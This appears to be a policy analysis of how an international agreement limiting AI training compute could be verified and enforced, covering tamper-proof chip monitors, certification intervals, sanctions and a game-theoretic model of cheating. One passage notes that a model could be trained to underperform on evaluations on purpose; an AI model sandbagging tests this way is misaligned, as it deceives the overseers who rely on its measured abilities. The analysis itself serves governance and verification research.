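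The most ambitious proposal builds verification into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. These processors could jointly confirm that training a model took less than a given amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure or how the developer trained it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the keys used to sign these confirmations. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say early ones may have to compromise on security. Each government would also have to be sure that the other had not built in a secret way to bypass the system.

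These processors could also enforce rules. In one design, a chip stops working unless its owner installs a software update about every three months. If several governments had to approve each update, any of them could stop the others' chips by doing nothing, much as an American president can restore sanctions by letting a waiver lapse.

Secrecy may limit verification more than technology does. The same cluster can serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that monitoring could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Better AI might also extract more from the stored data years later. He expects a vicious circle in which one side restricts access for fear of spying and the other, now less certain, demands more. He proposes letting the inspected side verify what the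 monitors collected and kept, but admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. To address the problem, the draft allows lighter physical access at sensitive sites, which would give a government that wanted to hide a violation good reason to do so there.

### Whether reported evaluations are authentic

An agreement could also require evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Under the draft, the technical body would use them to decide whether its compute limits were still low enough. Inspectors would need to know that the tested model was the one the developer had trained or put into use. They would have to establish this while the developer wanted to keep the model secret and the testers wanted to protect their questions.

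Secure areas inside a chip offer a partial solution. They run only software that both sides have approved, and neither side can see the other's data. The chip can confirm that the tested model is identical to the one in use. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a major power. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that Nvidia's version did not yet work across several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Until such tools are ready, testers could work in person at a monitored facility, roughly as the draft proposes, but this would give them more opportunity to learn the developer's secrets.

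An authentic test result may still be misleading, because a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. Petrie and colleagues call detecting this a very difficult open problem. An official could therefore certify that a model really received a certain score, but would have much less basis for certifying that it lacked a dangerous ability.

### A prohibited run between two certificates

Suppose an AI agreement copied the Iran act and required a certificate every 90 days. Suppose also that a cluster has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. At their combined 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It could start the day after one certificate and finish about two months before the next.

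| Size of run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's ban) | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's threshold) | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (Biden's reporting threshold) | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (the highest proposed ban) | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |

Under the draft's lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 chips, which is too small for satellites to identify reliably, could complete a prohibited run in 29 days. The smallest cluster that can finish within one certification period has T ÷ (r × t) chips, where T is the threshold, r the speed of each chip and t the length of the period. For a 90-day period, that is about 320 chips. Monthly certificates would raise the minimum only to about 960 chips, and would give opponents of the agreement three times as many occasions to attack it.

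Inspectors also can't make up for a gap in the record by inspecting more thoroughly afterwards. They can often measure a physical stock of enriched uranium later, but a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy and move while the chips go back to permitted work. Daley writes that detection at that stage "provides information, not a warning", because it leaves the other parties too little time to respond.

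Some things would therefore need continuous monitoring:

- the activity of every declared cluster that could complete a prohibited run within one certification period;
- chips that are supposed to be switched off;
- the movement of chips out of factories and declared facilities.

Inspectors could reconcile the register and repeat evaluations at intervals. The 90-day certificate would then confirm that the continuous record had no unexplained gaps. There is some precedent in arms control, where Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that inspectors from international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one treaty party to check another. They recommend continuous monitoring for AI too, with inspections as a backup.

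### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

A limit on compute restrains AI only indirectly, because a model's abilities also depend on the algorithms used to train it. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train at the start of a four-year presidential term would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP by the end, or 81 times less (3⁴). They estimate that 16 H100s would need two years for the first run. The second would take the same chips about nine days. The draft lets people keep that many chips without monitoring.

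Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. Models can also gain new abilities by running longer on each question, without a new training run.

The draft would ban research into more efficient training to slow this drift. If the ban worked, the threshold would stay meaningful for longer than the estimate of a third a year implies, because that estimate comes from a period without a ban. But research leaves fewer traces than a data centre. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and checks on where researchers work, and a small team with ordinary computers might go undetected by all of these.

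An official could therefore truthfully certify every 90 days that nobody had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, even as models trained with less compute became as capable as those the agreement was meant to prevent. To certify that the agreement still served its purpose, the official would have to judge which abilities are dangerous and how much compute they now require. The fourth condition of the Iran act also rests on judgement.

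Science alone can't settle how much risk to accept. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

The certificate would be more reliable if it covered only the numerical limit in force, and a separate technical review assessed whether that limit was still low enough. The draft has such a review, and the head of the technical body can tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. A new government in Washington or Beijing could therefore restore the looser limit just by withholding its consent.

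Negotiators could reverse this default by having the threshold fall automatically each year unless both powers agreed to stop. A government that wanted looser limits would then need the other's consent. The schedule would still depend on a forecast of algorithmic progress, and a single breakthrough like the transformer could offset two years of planned reductions.

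## Whether restored sanctions could secure an AI agreement

Western governments had suspended sanctions on Iran, so they could threaten to restore them. Two powers that both stop large AI training runs have less to withdraw, since each mainly gives the other its own restraint. Negotiators would therefore need to add other benefits that could be withdrawn if they wanted a penalty milder than ending the agreement.

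### What a government could put back

| Measure | When it starts to work | What the violator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip exports | At the next shipment | Chips already delivered |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | When cloud companies close the accounts | Models already trained and downloaded |
| Tariffs | At the next shipment, with slow economic effects | All its computing power |
| Refusal to renew hardware licences | When the current licence expires | Trained models, and any chips without the lock |
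| Freedom to resume training | When developers can restart | Any lead it gained in secret |

A chip export ban slows the growth of a country's computing power but leaves its existing chips running, and it might gain little time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a country whose AI is six months behind the leader's and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for restrictions on hardware, extends the catch-up time to only 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's ideas extends it to 14.9 months.

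The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it would have to start selling them before it could threaten to stop. But each delivery would permanently strengthen the country it might later want to punish. Renting out computing power would work better, because the owner keeps the chips and can cut off access.

Tariffs are easier to reverse than chip deliveries, but they don't stop a training run. The two countries also use tariffs in other disputes, so companies might blame an increase on a trade quarrel. The yearly review of China's trade status showed that the threat of higher tariffs can discourage investment even while both sides are complying.

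Hardware licences come closest to stopping the violation itself. Petrie and colleagues propose chips that would stop working unless one or more governments renewed their licences. They explain that refusing renewal is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because its owner could block a message telling it to stop. If licences lasted three months and expired on staggered dates, a chip would keep working for six weeks on average after the governments stopped renewing them.

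Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip without a licence could still do small-scale computing or approved tasks, such as running a particular model for customers, instead of shutting down completely. This would make the penalty less drastic, though a mistake in the list of permitted tasks would be hard to correct later. Nobody has built such chips yet.

### What nobody can take back

No sanction in the table can take back a trained model or what researchers have learned, and inspectors cannot confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a model.

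Cooperation can make this problem worse. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. One of its principles is that companies should publish nearly everything about how they train their models. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, says that other companies and countries should be able to catch up. Publication would make safety research easier to check and spread power more widely. But if the agreement collapsed, the United States could not take back the published research, and it would have lost its lead.

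Both countries would also have more computing power than when they signed. Kokotajlo expects a resumed race might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about six times slower. By the same reasoning, a race resumed with ten times the compute could go several times faster. The list also cites Tom Davidson's objection that the restrained compute is "dry tinder" because developers could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down.

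Kokotajlo proposes that governments destroy the data centres built after the deal if it collapses. In principle, this would return both sides to roughly where they started, but each would have to demolish some of its most valuable infrastructure just when it had stopped trusting the other to do the same. Chips that stop working without a licence signed by both sides would be a more plausible way to get a similar result, provided neither side could bypass the restriction.

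### Gan's model of the response window

The remaining remedy is to resume training, which works only if the injured country still has time to do so. Gan calls this time the response window. In his main example, a leader and a follower agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while safety research continues. The follower then secretly breaks the agreement and tries to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

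At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, twice the leader's six-month lead. Initially, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

During the pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore closes the same gap faster.

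| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

"Findings per month" is the average rate at which monitoring would expose a secret programme. If monitoring exposes the programme within the window, the leader restarts and the two countries race; otherwise, the follower gets its head start. A shorter window therefore needs more intensive monitoring, which costs more. At some point, a country would rather race openly than pay for the monitoring.

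Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for cheating successfully, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. The temptation to cheat is ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)], or 0.383. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, and a rate of one finding per month lowers a country's value by 27, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings per month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical window, 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this window in month 18.9, after which the agreement can no longer hold on these terms.

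The month in which cooperation ends depends heavily on values Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, close to the end of the pause, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5.

Gan also makes several simplifying assumptions:

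- Every finding is true and public, so there are no false alarms.
- The leader can restart immediately.
- The leader's own secret programme would always need 12 months to succeed. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the limit falls to month 12.4.
- A country that starts cheating can't stop, and the two sides don't renegotiate.
- The follower wins its prize by passing the level at which the leader stopped.

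The last assumption is doubtful. By Gan's own calculation, if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited all 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, reports that a secret project using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors might miss would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's follower is about as weak on its own, since its research matches what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce. The estimates differ mainly because Gan's follower has a much nearer target, though it can also copy the leader's ideas.

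The minimum monitoring in the model also deters cheating without reliably detecting it. A secret programme still has a 68 per cent chance of going unnoticed until it is too late. The follower wouldn't gain by cheating, because it also values cooperation, but a legislature might not accept that risk. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country is willing to fund.

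### The Iran timetables against this window

Gan assumes an instant response when he gives the date as month 18.9. He calculates that a one-month delay would bring the date forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9. The procedures for Iran took longer. The table shows how long cooperation could last if a country had to complete a similar procedure before restarting training. The figures for delays longer than two months, and for the 65-day snapback, are interpolated from Gan's catch-up times.

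| Procedure before restarting | Delay | Cooperation can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Month 18.9 |
| Security Council stage of the snapback | 30 days | About month 15 |
| Full snapback | 65 days | About month 10 |
| Iran review act: breach report, decision and time to introduce a bill | Up to 100 days | About month 6 |
| Wait for a 90-day certificate, then a full snapback | Up to 155 days | The first days only |
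| Longest period for companies to leave Iran in 2018 | 180 days | Never |

In the model, governments have about five months to respond at the start of the pause (12 minus 6.89 months). Waiting up to 90 days for a certificate and then 65 days for snapback could use up all of that time. An AI agreement would therefore have to let inspectors' findings start the procedure the same day, without waiting for a certificate. Even a fast procedure won't help if governments hesitate to use it, as the Europeans did for more than five years with Iran.

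They may have good reason to hesitate, because restarting makes sense only if the strategic position a country recovers is worth more than the added cost and danger of racing. The risks in Gan's game are milder than those in the scenario behind his model, which draws on the AI Futures Project's estimates. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes less dangerous and the threat becomes believable, but cooperation can then last only until month 10.4.

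A government that signs an agreement because it fears catastrophe would find it hard to threaten a new AI race credibly. This is the best argument for including smaller sanctions, such as chip licences, which hurt the violator without making everyone less safe.

### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke recommends an agreement that caps training compute for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire.

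An American presidential term lasts four years, so the decision on an extension would always fall in a later term than the signing. An extension would also need the parties' agreement, so a hostile new government could end the cap by refusing. To reduce this risk, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories move the agreement to its next phase without unanimity.

A party could also leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases this period on the possibility that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to rival the leaders. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could still keep its lead. If no outsider could catch up, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

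A four-month wait is too long if the danger is that a partner will cheat. In Gan's model, a leader that had to wait four months before restarting could sustain cooperation only until about month 4. Finke's agreement would need a separate, faster right to suspend the cap after a verified breach. The four-month wait would then apply only to withdrawals when nobody has cheated.

### Plan A and the election calendar

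AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. The group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. The scenario begins with a deal in 2029. AI then advances under shared limits until 2035, when both countries pause at about the level of the best human experts. They restart in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown".

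The deal would have to survive presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 and congressional elections every two years. The presidency changed parties after six of the nine presidential elections from 1992 to 2024. If that rate continued and each election were independent, the chance of at least one change of party before 2040 would be 89 per cent. The pause is also badly timed, because if it began in January 2035, Gan's month 18.9 would fall in July 2036, during a presidential campaign.

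In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A treats the United States as if one determined president could run it. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The AI Futures Project concedes that it knows more about AI than about politics, and it asks for research on how often such deals decay. Astral Codex Ten says the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal collapses, and cites how briefly the Iran agreement lasted.

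Unlike the Iran deal, Plan A includes a benefit that American voters would notice. As AI replaced most jobs, every citizen would receive a dividend, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033. Voters who lived on it might punish a president who endangered the deal. But the dividend would rise with the production of compute, so a candidate could also promise to raise it by loosening the limits.

Openness could also undermine the plan if it helped China catch up, because Gan's response window would then be shorter from the start. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, less than the critical window of 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement would become possible again. Plan A's transparency might cut the cost of monitoring that much, but nobody has measured the effect.

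### Three tests of a politicised certificate

Suppose an AI agreement set up a technical body, with staff from several countries, to report whether each party was within the limits. It would publish its findings regularly and report any unexplained gap at once. Its mandate and funding would continue until the parties jointly ended them. Governments would still issue certificates, but they would have to attach the body's findings.

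Sanctions could then return in three ways. Under automatic reinstatement, they return a fixed number of days after an adverse finding unless the parties agree to stop them. Under expedited reinstatement, the legislature must vote quickly after such a finding. Under discretionary reinstatement, the head of government decides whether to restore them.

| Situation | Automatic | Expedited | Discretionary |
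|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile new government refuses to certify a compliant partner | Nothing returns without an adverse finding | No quick vote without an adverse finding | Sanctions can return the same day |
| A friendly government certifies a violator | Sanctions return despite the certificate | A vote takes place, but a president can veto the result | Nothing happens |
| Only one partner holds competitive elections | The same deadline for both | A real check on only one side | An advantage for the leader who need not explain |

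If a new government is hostile to the agreement but its partner is complying, automatic reinstatement of sanctions protects the partner only if it is triggered by an adverse finding from the verification body. If a missing certificate were enough, a new president could end the benefits by doing nothing, as with the sanctions waivers for Iran. He could still impose a chip ban under other laws or withdraw from the agreement, but he would have to do so openly, with the body's favourable finding on the record. He might also weaken the body by withholding money or refusing to appoint staff, so its funding should be paid several years ahead.

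Hardware could make it harder to leave the agreement suddenly. Petrie and colleagues describe commitments that a chip's owner cannot revoke for a fixed period. If both governments made 12-month commitments and renewed them every six months, those chips would stay restricted for at least six months after a new president took office. But the same commitments would stop a president who supported the agreement from responding to a breach, and a six-month delay is longer than Gan's model allows. The chips would need an exception that a signed finding from the technical body could trigger.

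Under the Iran review act, a president friendly to a violator can keep Congress from using the fast procedure for restoring sanctions. An AI agreement could instead let a technical finding of a violation trigger that procedure. Congress would then get its vote, although the president could still veto the bill. Automatic reinstatement would avoid the veto, but officials who opposed the sanctions could still neglect to enforce them, much as Russia and China refused to recognise the restored UN sanctions on Iran.

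A president might also certify a violator in good faith, because the breach is small or because he believes that punishing it would restart a catastrophic race. A rule that allowed only full compliance or full collapse would encourage him to overlook the breach. If the first penalty were a partial loss of cloud access or the non-renewal of a few licences, he could admit the breach and accept the consequences.

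Only the United States holds competitive elections, so China would know the date of each one and could wait for a more favourable government. It could also time a breakout for the roughly 11 weeks between a presidential election and the inauguration, when a major decision is hardest for the United States to make. The United States would have no such schedule for changes of leadership in China. It would also learn little from a Chinese certificate, because the official who signed it would answer to the leadership that had decided whether to comply.

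Automatic reinstatement suits this case best, since a deadline would keep running through an American transition. China would need equal protection, because it could reasonably fear that the next American president would leave the agreement. Iran's extra enrichment led to a dispute over whether it was a breach or a remedy. To avoid a similar dispute, an AI agreement should state which obligations a compliant party may suspend if the other party leaves or restores sanctions without a finding of noncompliance, and it should treat that suspension as lawful.

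### Whether the design is worth having

The case for this design is that it makes the easiest course the right one in all three situations. If nobody acts, a compliant partner keeps its benefits and a violator loses some of them. A new president can still overrule the technical body, but can't hide the other side's compliance by refusing to sign. Smaller sanctions also let governments respond to a breach before they have to choose between ignoring it and racing to develop AI.

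Critics could reply that the design moves the political fight into the technical body, since whoever controlled its staff or methods would control the sanctions. Finke warns that a rule based on the absence of AI accidents would tempt someone to cause one, and an automatic sanction would similarly reward anyone who could fake a violation. Detectors of hidden training also raise false alarms. A mistaken restart would be more dangerous than a mistaken tariff because it could cause the catastrophe that the agreement was meant to prevent.

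NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, raises the more basic objection that counting and capping suit weapons but not AI, a general-purpose technology for which countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection is weaker against a limit on very large training runs, which inspectors can at least partly measure. Using chips as the reward is more vulnerable to it, because a country that already sees export controls as an attempt to hold it back may not believe that they would end if it complied.

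Governments could withdraw cloud access and licences automatically and in stages, because they can restore them after an error. Resuming training by mistake would be more dangerous, so it should require a deliberate decision by the injured government, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days to check the evidence and hear the other side. At Gan's standard monitoring cost, a month's delay shortens the agreement by about four months. At half that cost, cooperation with a month's delay can last until month 30.6, almost a year longer than with an instant response at the standard cost. Cheaper monitoring would therefore give governments time to confirm that a violation was real.
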